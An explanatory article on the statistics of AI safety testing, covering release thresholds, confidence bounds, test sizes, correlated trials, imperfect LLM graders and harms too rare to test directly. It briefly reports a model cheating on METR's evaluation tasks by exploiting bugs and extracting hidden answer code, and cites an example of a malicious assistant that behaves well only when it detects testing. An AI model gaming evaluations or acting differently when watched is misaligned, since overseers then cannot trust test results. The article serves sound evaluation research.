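# Statistical validity of safety testing for AI systems: multiple testing, distribution shift and test coverage

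## What a passed safety test does and does not show

Safety testing of an AI system means running it on a sample of inputs, counting how often it does something harmful, and deciding from the count whether people should use it. The sample is tiny compared with the system's later use, so the decision is a statistical inference, and a tester can work out in advance how often such inferences go wrong. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, trace the statistical methods for this to the 1920s and 1930s, when Ronald Fisher developed the significance test and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson turned testing into a decision rule with a controlled long-run error rate. Developers of AI systems train them further on new data, rewrite their instructions, connect them to new tools or compress them to cut running costs,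 and some systems now rewrite parts of their own code. After each change, somebody must decide again, from a finite number of tests, whether the new version is safe enough.

In an invented example, a company's customer-support agent handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. The agent consists of a language model, a prompt (the written instructions the model receives before each conversation), tools for looking up accounts and changing orders, and the software that connects them. It occasionally discloses one customer's data to another, and the owner requires that this happen in fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000. An agent just inside that limit would still make nearly 1,000 disclosures a month. A real company might well want a stricter limit, but the reasoning would be the same. An engineer has now given the agent a refund tool, and the owner must decide whether to release this *modified system*,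 which has no operating record, unlike the *incumbent*, the version in use until now.

The owner wants to know the modified system's *harm rate*, the probability that one conversation produces a disclosure under stated conditions and by a stated scoring rule. A system counts as unsafe if its harm rate is at or above the *harm threshold* of 1 in 1,000. The owner cannot observe the harm rate directly and can only watch a finite number of conversations. The owner therefore decides to run 3,000 test conversations and release the agent only if none contains a disclosure.

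### Two ways to be wrong

The rule can pass an agent whose harm rate is at or above the threshold (a *false pass*), or it can fail a safe agent. The largest probability of a false pass that a procedure allows is its *significance level*, written alpha. An agent that leaks in exactly 1 conversation in 1,000 has a 0.999 probability of completing one conversation without a leak. Its probability of completing 3,000 independent conversations without a leak is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or 4.97%. Worse agents pass less often, so alpha for the owner's rule is just under 5%.

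*Power* is the probability that a safe system passes. Repeating the same calculation with other harm rates shows that power depends on how safe the system is.

| True harm rate | Disclosures a month | By the owner's definition | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2,000 | unsafe | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | unsafe | 5.0% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 500 | safe | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | safe | 74% |
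| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | safe | 97% |

An agent at half the threshold fails this test about four times in five. A failed test is therefore poor evidence that the agent is unsafe, and an owner who treats it as good evidence will discard good work. A test should be judged on how often it passes safe agents as well as how often it passes unsafe ones. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for letting AI systems modify themselves only on statistical evidence, treats power as a separate requirement because a gate that rejects every modification makes no false acceptances.

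### Why the test should start from "unsafe"

A hypothesis test starts with an assumption, the *null hypothesis*, which is rejected only if it would make the data improbable. The owner's null hypothesis is that the agent is unsafe. An unsafe agent would be unlikely to complete 3,000 conversations without a failure, so if the agent does, the owner can reject that hypothesis.

Researchers tend to start from the opposite assumption, because they usually learn to test a null hypothesis of "no effect", which in safety work becomes "no harm". Suppose a second team assumes that its agent leaks in no more than 1 conversation in 1,000 and tests this assumption on 250 conversations. At the 5% level, the team needs two disclosures to reject the assumption. With none or one, the result is "not significant" and the team releases the agent. An agent that leaks once in 200 conversations, five times the threshold,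 passes this test with probability 64%. Starting from the wrong null hypothesis also means that the team can improve its chance of release by testing less. If it cuts the test to 50 conversations, where a single disclosure is enough to reject the assumption, the same agent passes with probability 78%, and with no tests at all it would always pass.

Failing to find harm in a test does not show that there is none. The usual measure is the *p-value*, the probability of data at least as far from the null hypothesis as those observed, if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis hold. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists that a p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A large p-value means only that the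 data are not unusual under the null hypothesis, and the same data may be just as ordinary under many others. A safe agent would ordinarily produce zero disclosures in 250 conversations, but an agent at the threshold of one disclosure in 1,000 conversations would also do so 77.9% of the time, by the calculation in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the second team had taken as its null hypothesis that the agent was unsafe, no outcome of 250 conversations could have earned a pass at the 5% level. Even the largest of the eight published test suites that Kaur examined, with 2,100 items, would find no harm 12.2% of the time in a system that does harm once in 1,000 trials.

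Regulators of other products have faced the same problem. Under the European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, field studies start from the assumption that a pesticide does harm. One reason the guidance gives is that people often take the usual test's failure to disprove "no effect" to mean that there are no effects at all. For genetically modified crops, *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* describes the same reversed test, sometimes called a "proof of safety", and counts it an advantage that whoever wants to demonstrate safety must run large, well-replicated experiments. The drawback is that a safe product stays off the market if it has been tested too little. That seems acceptable where a false pass means a thousand privacy breaches a month and a wrong failure means more testing.

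*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) controls the probability of stopping testing while unseen kinds of failure are still too likely to appear. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) sets in advance a criterion for concluding that no new type of misbehaviour occurs more often than about 2.9 times in 100,000 samples: no new type may turn up 10 times or more among some 700,000 samples. A type at that rate would turn up about 20 times on average, and fewer than 10 times with a probability of about 0.5%. Allowing for ten such types gives a total error probability of 5%. The conclusion depends on two stated assumptions, that no more than ten new types exist and that the search finds every type that reaches 10 cases.

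Some safety arguments compare an estimate with a limit without a statistical test. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an imagined organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. Whether that is good evidence depends on how much data produced the 0.18. If the score were a simple proportion, such as 9 failures in 50 trials, a true failure rate as high as 0.29 would still be compatible with the data at the 95% level.

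### What "95% confidence" refers to

From 3,000 clean conversations, the owner can also compute a *confidence bound*, here an upper limit on the harm rate. At a 95% confidence level, the limit is 0.0998%, just under 1 in 1,000. The 95% means that, if the assumptions hold, at least 95% of the upper limits computed this way will be at or above the true rate. Any one limit is either right or wrong, so the 95% is not the probability that the agent is safe.

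If every version a company builds leaks in exactly 1 conversation in 1,000, about one version in twenty will pass the 3,000-conversation test, with its 95% confidence bound below the threshold. Every version that passes is unsafe, even though the method has its stated error rate of 5%. Greenland and colleagues make the same point about significance levels. When someone rejects a null hypothesis that is true, the chance of error in that case is 100%, whatever the significance level.

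The misreading is very common. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no real difference. Other researchers have since criticised the questionnaire's method, though later studies using it also found widespread error. It is still better to report confidence bounds. In another study in the review, 39% of students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% when they saw the result as a confidence interval.

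Calculating the probability that the agent is safe requires a starting belief, which Bayes' rule updates using the test result. The odds after the test equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Suppose, for simplicity, that every version is either bad, leaking once in 1,000 conversations, or good, leaking once in 10,000. A bad version passes with probability 4.97% and a good one with probability 74.1%, so a pass multiplies the odds that the version is bad by 0.067, or roughly one fifteenth.

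Two versions can pass the same test, at the same significance level and with the same confidence bound, and still differ in how likely they are to be bad, because that also depends on what the owner believed before the test. If the engineer has only reworded a greeting, and past experience suggests that one such edit in ten produces a bad version, passing the test lowers the odds that the version is bad from 1:9 to 1:134, a probability of 0.7%. If the team has rebuilt the agent around a new model, and nine such rebuilds in ten have turned out bad, passing lowers the odds from 9:1 to 0.6:1, a probability of 38%.

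Whether either figure is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Kaur's rule is to release the system if the odds that it is unsafe are no greater than the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from releasing an unsafe system. If a bad release does a hundred times as much harm as a needless delay, the odds must be 1 to 100 or lower. The reworded agent meets that threshold, but the rebuilt one is far from meeting it.

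How much a passed test shows depends on both the starting belief and how often an unsafe system would misbehave during testing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that is equally likely to be harmless or malicious, where a malicious one writes insecure code in 1% of tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the assistant is malicious falls below 1 in 20,000. The paper presents this as a naïve argument. If the rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the same clean tests would leave a probability of 27%. And if a malicious assistant can tell tests from real work and behaves well in tests, it is as sure to pass as a harmless one, so the probability stays at 50%.

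A significance level limits how often unsafe systems pass, whatever anyone believed about their safety before the test. This is a good reason to base a release rule on it, since the owner doesn't have to settle disputes about those beliefs. But the owner would have to settle them to work out the probability that a system that passed is safe.

### What a result belongs to

A harm rate measured before a change to an AI system describes the old version, and whether it still roughly holds for the new version is an empirical question. This applies to many kinds of change. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and compression rounds them. A new prompt leaves the weights alone but changes what the model reads. A new tool changes what the agent can reach, and new surrounding software changes how its messages are handled. Teams can also change settings such as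 the degree of randomness in the system's replies. The statistics are the same when a system modifies itself without an engineer.

Three different objects can pass a test, and it matters which one did.

| Object | What must stay fixed | One trial | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Weights and settings | One scored reply to a test prompt | A claim about the model's replies under that test's format |
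| Model with its prompt and tools | Also the prompt, tools and surrounding software | One complete conversation | A claim about that agent |
| Training procedure | Training data, training rules and scoring | One complete training run, with the resulting model's score | A claim about the average over future runs |

The frozen model is often the wrong thing to test, and the support agent is an example. On its own, the model can't access customer accounts, so a perfect score on a privacy test is no evidence about what it does once it has the look-up tool.

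Suppose the company retrains its model every week on new support tickets, and last week's version passed the test. Wu and colleagues argue that this certifies last week's version but not the weekly training procedure. A trial of the procedure is a whole training run, with its own random choices, so 3,000 conversations with one week's model count as a single trial. Certifying the procedure would not certify each week's model either, because that certificate covers only the average harm rate across runs. If 19 runs in 20 produce a model that leaks once in 10,000 conversations and the twentieth produces one that leaks once in 100, the average harm rate is about 6 in 10,000. The procedure is then below the threshold of 1 in 1,000, but one week in twenty the company releases a model that leaks at ten times that threshold.

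A test result also depends on the questions and the scoring rule. NIST, the United States standards institute, warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) that performance on a test's fixed set of questions can differ from performance on the wider population of similar questions, and that the two need different calculations. Kaur argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model at all, since changing how testers provoke or score harm changes the rate even when the model stays the same. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 as an example of an unclear unit. It reports 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had drawn five replies to each prompt. The figure therefore counts prompts, whereas users receive replies, and the rate per reply cannot be calculated from the card. To avoid such confusion, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation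 of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, has evaluators set a protocol that specifies which items the test includes and how they format prompts, query the model and score its output.

### Three conditions for any claim

Even if the owner has chosen the right null hypothesis, tested the whole agent and fixed the scoring rule, the 3,000 clean conversations support a claim about next month's million conversations only under three conditions, which Kaur sets out for safety evaluations in general.

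A safety test needs enough independent trials. The figure of 4.97% holds only if the 3,000 conversations were independent. If testers produced them by rewording 100 scripts, the test provides weaker evidence than 3,000 independent conversations would.

The trials must also represent real use. NAAIMES calls for tests of customer-facing applications to approximate real prompts, interaction styles and difficulty. Suppose that 1 real conversation in 200 involves a request to merge two accounts, and that the agent discloses data in half of these. Its harm rate is then 1 in 400, well over the threshold. But if the test conversations include no such requests, the agent can pass however many are run.

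Finally, the tests must cover the behaviours that matter. In Kaur's version of this condition, good behaviour must extend beyond the wordings in the test. A model may have learned to refuse one phrasing of a request for someone else's address but still answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. Adding more test conversations in the familiar phrasing would tighten the confidence bound without revealing that weakness.

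## Choosing a confidence level and a number of tests for one version

The rule of 3,000 clean conversations uses preset numbers. To choose the numbers for a new version, the owner turns the tolerable harm into a harm threshold, chooses alpha, computes the number of trials, checks the power, fixes the scoring rule and only then runs the test. The owner should write these choices down before the first test conversation, because someone who has already seen the results can adjust any of them until a fail becomes a pass.

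### The threshold and alpha

The harm threshold is the number of harms the owner would tolerate in a period, divided by the number of uses in that period, so it has to fall if the agent is used more. At 3,000,000 conversations a month, the 1,000 disclosures the owner now tolerates would give a threshold of 1 in 3,000, and a test designed for the old threshold would be too small for the new one.

A single threshold applies equally whether the agent reveals an order number or somebody's bank details. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to NIST by researchers at Princeton University, criticises standard accuracy measures for a similar limitation: they cannot distinguish a mostly safe agent from one whose rare failures do irreversible harm. An owner can set a lower threshold for more harmful disclosures and test for them separately.

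Alpha should depend on what a false pass costs. Suppose that a leaking version stays in use for two months before anyone notices, and that each disclosure costs the company $500. A version exactly at the threshold would cost $1,000,000 if it passed, so the expected loss from testing it is $50,000 with alpha at 5% and $10,000 with alpha at 1%. A version that leaks at twice the threshold would cost $2,000,000, but its expected loss at the 5% level is only about $5,000 because it passes about once in 400 attempts.

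Moving from 5% to 1% takes about 1,600 more clean conversations, or about $8,000 if each costs $5 to run and grade. The stricter test is worth that expense if at least one in five new versions is at the threshold, leaving out the cost of failing more safe versions. Nothing in the calculation favors the customary 5%, and a company whose disclosures cost more might well choose a level below 1%.

### How many clean trials

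An agent with harm rate p completes n independent trials without harm with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound after n clean trials is the harm rate at which this probability equals alpha, since an agent with any higher rate would be even less likely to produce so clean a result. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to alpha and solving for p gives

p = 1 − alpha^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly −ln(alpha)/n. Since ln(0.05) is −2.996, the 95% upper bound after n clean trials is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". The 99% bound is about 4.6/n.

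After 1,000 conversations without a disclosure, the exact 95% upper bound on the disclosure rate is 0.299%. The result therefore does not rule out about 2,990 disclosures a month, nearly three times what the owner tolerates.

Solving the same equation for n gives the size of the test: n = ln(alpha)/ln(1 − threshold), rounded up. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the owner needs 2,995 clean trials at an alpha of 5%, 4,603 at 1% and 6,905 at 0.1%. Extra confidence requires fairly few additional trials, but a lower threshold requires many more, because the number of trials is roughly inversely proportional to the threshold. If the owner would tolerate only 50 disclosures a month, the threshold would be 1 in 20,000 and the test would need 59,914 clean conversations. Direct testing soon becomes impractical for harms far rarer than 1 in 10,000.

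### When a disclosure turns up

The same reasoning works when the test finds failures. With k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the harm rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability alpha. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, bound, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. In 2,995 conversations, one disclosure raises the 95% upper bound from 0.100% to 0.158%, two raise it to 0.210% and three to 0.259%.

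A release test needs a one-sided bound, but software often returns a two-sided interval by default, with a 2.5% error probability at each end. After 2,995 clean conversations, the upper end of that interval is 0.123%, and an owner who compares it with the threshold is testing at an alpha of 2.5%.

Many published AI evaluations use a simpler interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended it for evaluations with many questions. But when a test finds no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 0%, however many conversations the owner ran.

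Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, checking how often each kind of interval contained the true success rate set in the simulation. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results to estimate their variability, were also too narrow. The Wilson interval, an approximation designed for proportions, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform starting belief came close to their stated levels even in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues prefer these two to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which was wider than necessary. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with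 fewer than 100 items, based on simulations.

The choice of method is different for a release test on a rare harm. In their main simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and scored each method across that range, whereas the owner needs protection at a single rate, 1 in 1,000. The next table applies each method's one-sided 95% upper bound to a test with no failures.

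| Method | Clean conversations needed to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000 | Chance that an agent at the threshold passes |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 1 | 99.9% |
| Bootstrap | 1 | 99.9% |
| Wilson | 2,703 | 6.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform starting belief | 2,994 | 5.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2,995 | 5.0% |

With the Wilson bound, a third more threshold-level agents pass than the owner has agreed to. The Clopper-Pearson bound keeps the rate of false passes at or below alpha for every harm rate, but it has to be wider to do so. The central limit theorem approximation is unreliable here even with thousands of trials, because its accuracy depends on the expected number of failures, and an agent at the threshold produces only about three in 3,000 conversations.

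### Enough power to pass a good agent

Even a version that leaks once in 10,000 conversations passes the test of 2,995 clean conversations only 74% of the time. Cutting alpha to 1% raises the requirement to 4,603 clean conversations, and the same version then passes only 63% of the time.

The remedy is a larger test that allows some failures. All the designs below have an alpha of 5% at a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

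| Disclosures allowed | Test conversations | Power if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Power if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 99% | 46% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | over 99.9% | 82% |

The right design depends on how safe the owner expects a good version to be. If the engineers usually achieve a disclosure rate of 1 in 10,000, a test with one permitted disclosure is sensible. It takes 1,747 more conversations and reduces the share of these versions that wrongly fail from 26% to 8%. If the engineers usually achieve only 1 in 2,000, the owner needs a test more than six times the minimum size, and improving the agent may be cheaper than proving that it is good enough.

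The owner has to pick a row before testing. If an owner plans for 2,995 conversations with no disclosures, sees one disclosure, and then extends the test to 4,742 conversations, an agent whose disclosure rate is exactly at the threshold gets two chances to pass. The real alpha is then 7.6%.

### A test that may stop early

A planned sequential test lets the owner look at the results as they arrive without this problem. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, the tester compares two harm rates, here 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. After each conversation, the tester divides the probability of all the results so far under the lower rate by their probability under the higher rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean conversation multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each disclosure divides it by 10.

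The owner passes the agent as soon as the ratio reaches 20 and fails it if the ratio first falls to one tenth. The upper limit is 1 divided by alpha, which keeps the probability of a false pass at 5% or less. The lower limit keeps the probability of failing an agent that leaks once in 10,000 conversations at 10% or less. An agent with no disclosures passes after 3,327 conversations. It takes 2,557 clean conversations to offset one disclosure, so an agent with a single disclosure passes after 5,885 conversations. An agent with two disclosures within roughly the first 2,560 conversations fails.

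An agent that leaks once in 10,000 conversations passes this test about 96% of the time and needs about 4,100 conversations on average, about a third fewer than the 6,294 in the fixed design with similar power. The drawback is that the length of the test isn't known in advance. If an agent's harm rate is between the two design rates, near 1 in 2,500, the ratio can stay between the limits for a long time, so an owner with a fixed budget has to decide beforehand to count an unfinished test as a fail.

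*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applies both kinds of test to claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. Each trial is one attempt at the dangerous task, and the null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at or above a threshold rate. The paper derives exact tests and power curves for a fixed number of attempts, and a version of the sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. It also gives corrections for testing several capabilities at once.

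Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue that one success is enough to show that a model can do something, while repeated failures only put an upper bound on how often it succeeds. A model that fails a task ten times out of ten could still have a success rate as high as 26%, by the zero-failure formula at the 95% level. They report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the evaluations' own policy claims. The abstract does not name these evaluations, so the claim is hard to check, but it is plausible because even the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined was too small for a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

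### Trials that repeat one another

All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Test prompts take a lot of work to write, so a team might write 300 and collect ten replies to each. The 3,000 results are not independent, because an agent that has leaked once on a prompt is more likely to leak on it again. Ten replies to one prompt therefore give less information than one reply to each of ten prompts.

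The loss follows from the variance of a sum. If each of m results from one prompt has variance v, and any two of them have correlation rho, their sum has variance mv + m(m − 1)·rho·v. For m independent results it would be only mv. The ratio between the two is the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1) × rho

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With ten replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 3,000 results are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. If all 3,000 are clean, the 95% upper bound is 0.55% instead of 0.10%, which corresponds to at most about 5,500 disclosures a month.

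For example, suppose an agent leaks half the time on one kind of prompt, which makes up 1 prompt in 500, and never leaks on any other. Its harm rate is 1 in 1,000, exactly at the threshold, and the correlation between replies to the same prompt is almost 0.5. The agent has a 5% chance of producing no leaks on 3,000 separate prompts, but a 55% chance on 300 prompts with ten replies each, because more often than not the 300 include no prompt of the bad kind. The effective sample size of 545 gives 58%, so the formula is a good guide here, though it is only an approximation when failures are this rare.

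More replies to the same prompts don't help much. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.5, 300 prompts can't give an effective sample size above 600, however many replies the team collects. To reach an effective sample size of 2,995 with ten replies per prompt, the team would need about 1,650 prompts.

A test with no failures gives no information about the correlation, because 3,000 identical results don't show whether failures would have come in clusters. The owner has to take the correlation from earlier tests in which the agent did fail, or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1, and count the 300 prompts as 300 trials.

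Clustering can have a large effect in real evaluations. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large, which gives a design effect of about 9.3 and an effective sample size of roughly 1,000. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so testers can't assume that one test's design effect applies to another. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction makes intervals too narrow when there are few questions. In their simulation of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters achieved its stated confidence level at every sample size.

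### These prompts or all such prompts

Repeated replies are still useful, because a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on a later attempt, and a single reply per prompt easily misses this. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled the same safety prompts many times and found that models with similar scores on a few replies per prompt could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. Broadwater treats the replies as independent trials and concedes that the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if the replies are correlated.

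Whether repeated runs count as more evidence depends on which harm rate the owner wants to know. NIST's February 2026 report, AI 800-3, calls performance on the test's own questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population of questions *generalized accuracy*. If the owner wants the harm rate on these 300 prompts, all 3,000 replies are useful, because the choice of prompts adds no random error. If the owner wants the rate on all prompts of this kind, they also have to allow for the chance involved in drawing these 300. A release decision needs the second rate because customers will send other prompts too.

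NIST compared methods of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but a wider one than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions, so a developer could truthfully report a significant improvement that might not extend to new questions.

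NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI system. These models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required further assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency in replies to the same question. For example, a set of AI systems averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Their results on individual questions were more consistent in the table task, but their performance varied more from one question to the next.

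This split can help testers decide whether to add questions or collect more replies to each one. Where results differ mainly between questions, new questions help more than repeated replies. In Miller's example, difficulty is spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest question. Compared with one reply per question, two replies cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. The Princeton submission gives a practical reason to check whether failures are consistent. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, engineers can find and repair the fault, whereas unpredictable failures give them little specific to repair.

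### What counts as a failure

The owner must also decide what counts as a disclosure. If the agent mentions another customer's order number without a name, some testers would call that a disclosure and others would not. Counting six such cases in 3,000 otherwise clean conversations would raise the 95% upper bound from 0.10% to 0.39%.

The scoring rule can matter far more than that. METR (2026), which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would work on it, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

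| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest for the same model and the same attempts. The confidence interval for the standard method excludes the other two estimates because it accounts for chance in the sample but not for the choice of scoring rule. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

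Discarding the doubtful attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The owner of the support agent risks the same problem by discarding conversations that crash or time out. If the agent tends to time out while merging two accounts, and that is also when it leaks, discarding unfinished conversations removes the cases the test was meant to find. It is safer to decide in advance to rerun these conversations or count them as failures.

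### A grader that misses harms

Reading thousands of conversations takes people a long time, so teams often have a second language model grade them. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real disclosures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean conversations it leaves unflagged.

If the grader flags 80% of disclosures and never raises a false alarm, an agent at the threshold produces a flag in only 1 conversation in 1,250. It then has a 9.1% chance of completing 2,995 conversations without a flag, so the missed disclosures nearly double alpha. To bring alpha back to 5%, the owner needs 3,744 conversations without a flag.

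A grader can agree closely with human readers and still produce misleading results. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a disclosure, a grader that never flags anything agrees with the humans 99.9% of the time and misses every disclosure. Arawjo found that in studies comparing systems, statistical tests on uncorrected grader scores produced too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, in which people label a small sample and the analyst uses it to estimate the grader's bias and subtract that bias from the results.

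For a simple rate, epidemiologists worked out a correction in the 1970s, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which a flag can arise, a disclosure that the grader catches and a clean conversation that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

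Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this estimate with a confidence interval. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the first of the two equations to adjust the threshold instead of the flagged rate. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 for disclosures becomes about 1.8 in 1,000 for flags.

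When harm is rare, both corrections depend heavily on the exact specificity, because false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases. Nine flags in 3,000 conversations correspond to a disclosure rate of 0.125% if the specificity is 99.8%, and to 0.25% if it is 99.9%. Measuring specificity that precisely would take thousands of human-labelled conversations. False alarms also greatly reduce the test's power. At a specificity of 99.9%, even an agent that never leaks would need a test of roughly 15,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of passing. Having a person read every flagged conversation takes much less work, since at that specificity there would be about three false alarms in 3,000 conversations. The correction then has to account only for missed disclosures.

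The owner still has to estimate sensitivity from examples. If the grader catches 40 of 50 known disclosures, its observed sensitivity is 80%, but at the 97.5% confidence level the true figure could be as low as 66%. A cautious owner can allow half of alpha for error about the grader and half for error about the agent. The test then needs about 5,560 conversations without a confirmed disclosure, nearly twice the original number. Checking the grader against more known disclosures would reduce the number needed. Since real disclosures are rare, the team will probably have to plant them, and planted disclosures may be easier to spot than the agent's own.

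The corrected estimate becomes less precise as the grader gets weaker. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) defines J as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², so halving J quadruples it. The paper also shows that the correction can amplify bias when the examples used to measure the grader come from a different model than the one under test.

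This mistake is likely with a modified system. The grader may have learned to spot disclosures in the old agent's account summaries, while the new refund tool leaks names in payment confirmations. If the grader catches only 40% of these leaks, an agent at the threshold has a 30% chance of getting through 2,995 conversations without a flag, even though the grader did well on last month's examples. The owner should therefore measure the grader again on the kinds of disclosure the new version could make.

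## Harms too rare to measure by direct testing

Ruling out a harm rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million independent trials without a failure, by the zero-failure formula. Suppose the support agent could use its new refund tool to pay one customer's money to another, and the owner requires that this happen less than once a month on average. At a million conversations a month, the threshold is one in a million. The test would need as many conversations as three months of real use and, at $5 each, would cost about $15 million. As with the shorter zero-failure test, even a version with a tenth of the threshold rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

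### Aircraft and cars

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A flight-critical component of a commercial aircraft should have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion flights without a failure, or 30 billion hours. Ten thousand copies of the system, running day and night, would need about 340 years to accumulate those hours.

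NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish reliability this high. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers repair faults, also need too much testing. Having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities does not help either, because the multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and no experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates.

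The owner of the support agent would have the same difficulty with a filter that checks every refund. If the agent attempts a wrong payment in 1 conversation in 1,000, and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 of those attempts, about one wrong payment gets through per million conversations. The filter's miss rate has to be measured on the agent's own mistakes, because whatever confused the agent may confuse the filter too. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 such mistakes, all caught, and the agent would need about three million conversations to make that many.

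Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites 1993 work by Littlewood and Strigini on the same limit, and notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. This is hard because, if someone starts with a uniform belief about the harm rate and sees n clean trials, the probability that the next n trials will also be clean is only about one half. Three million clean conversations would leave roughly even odds of at least one wrong payment in the next three million.

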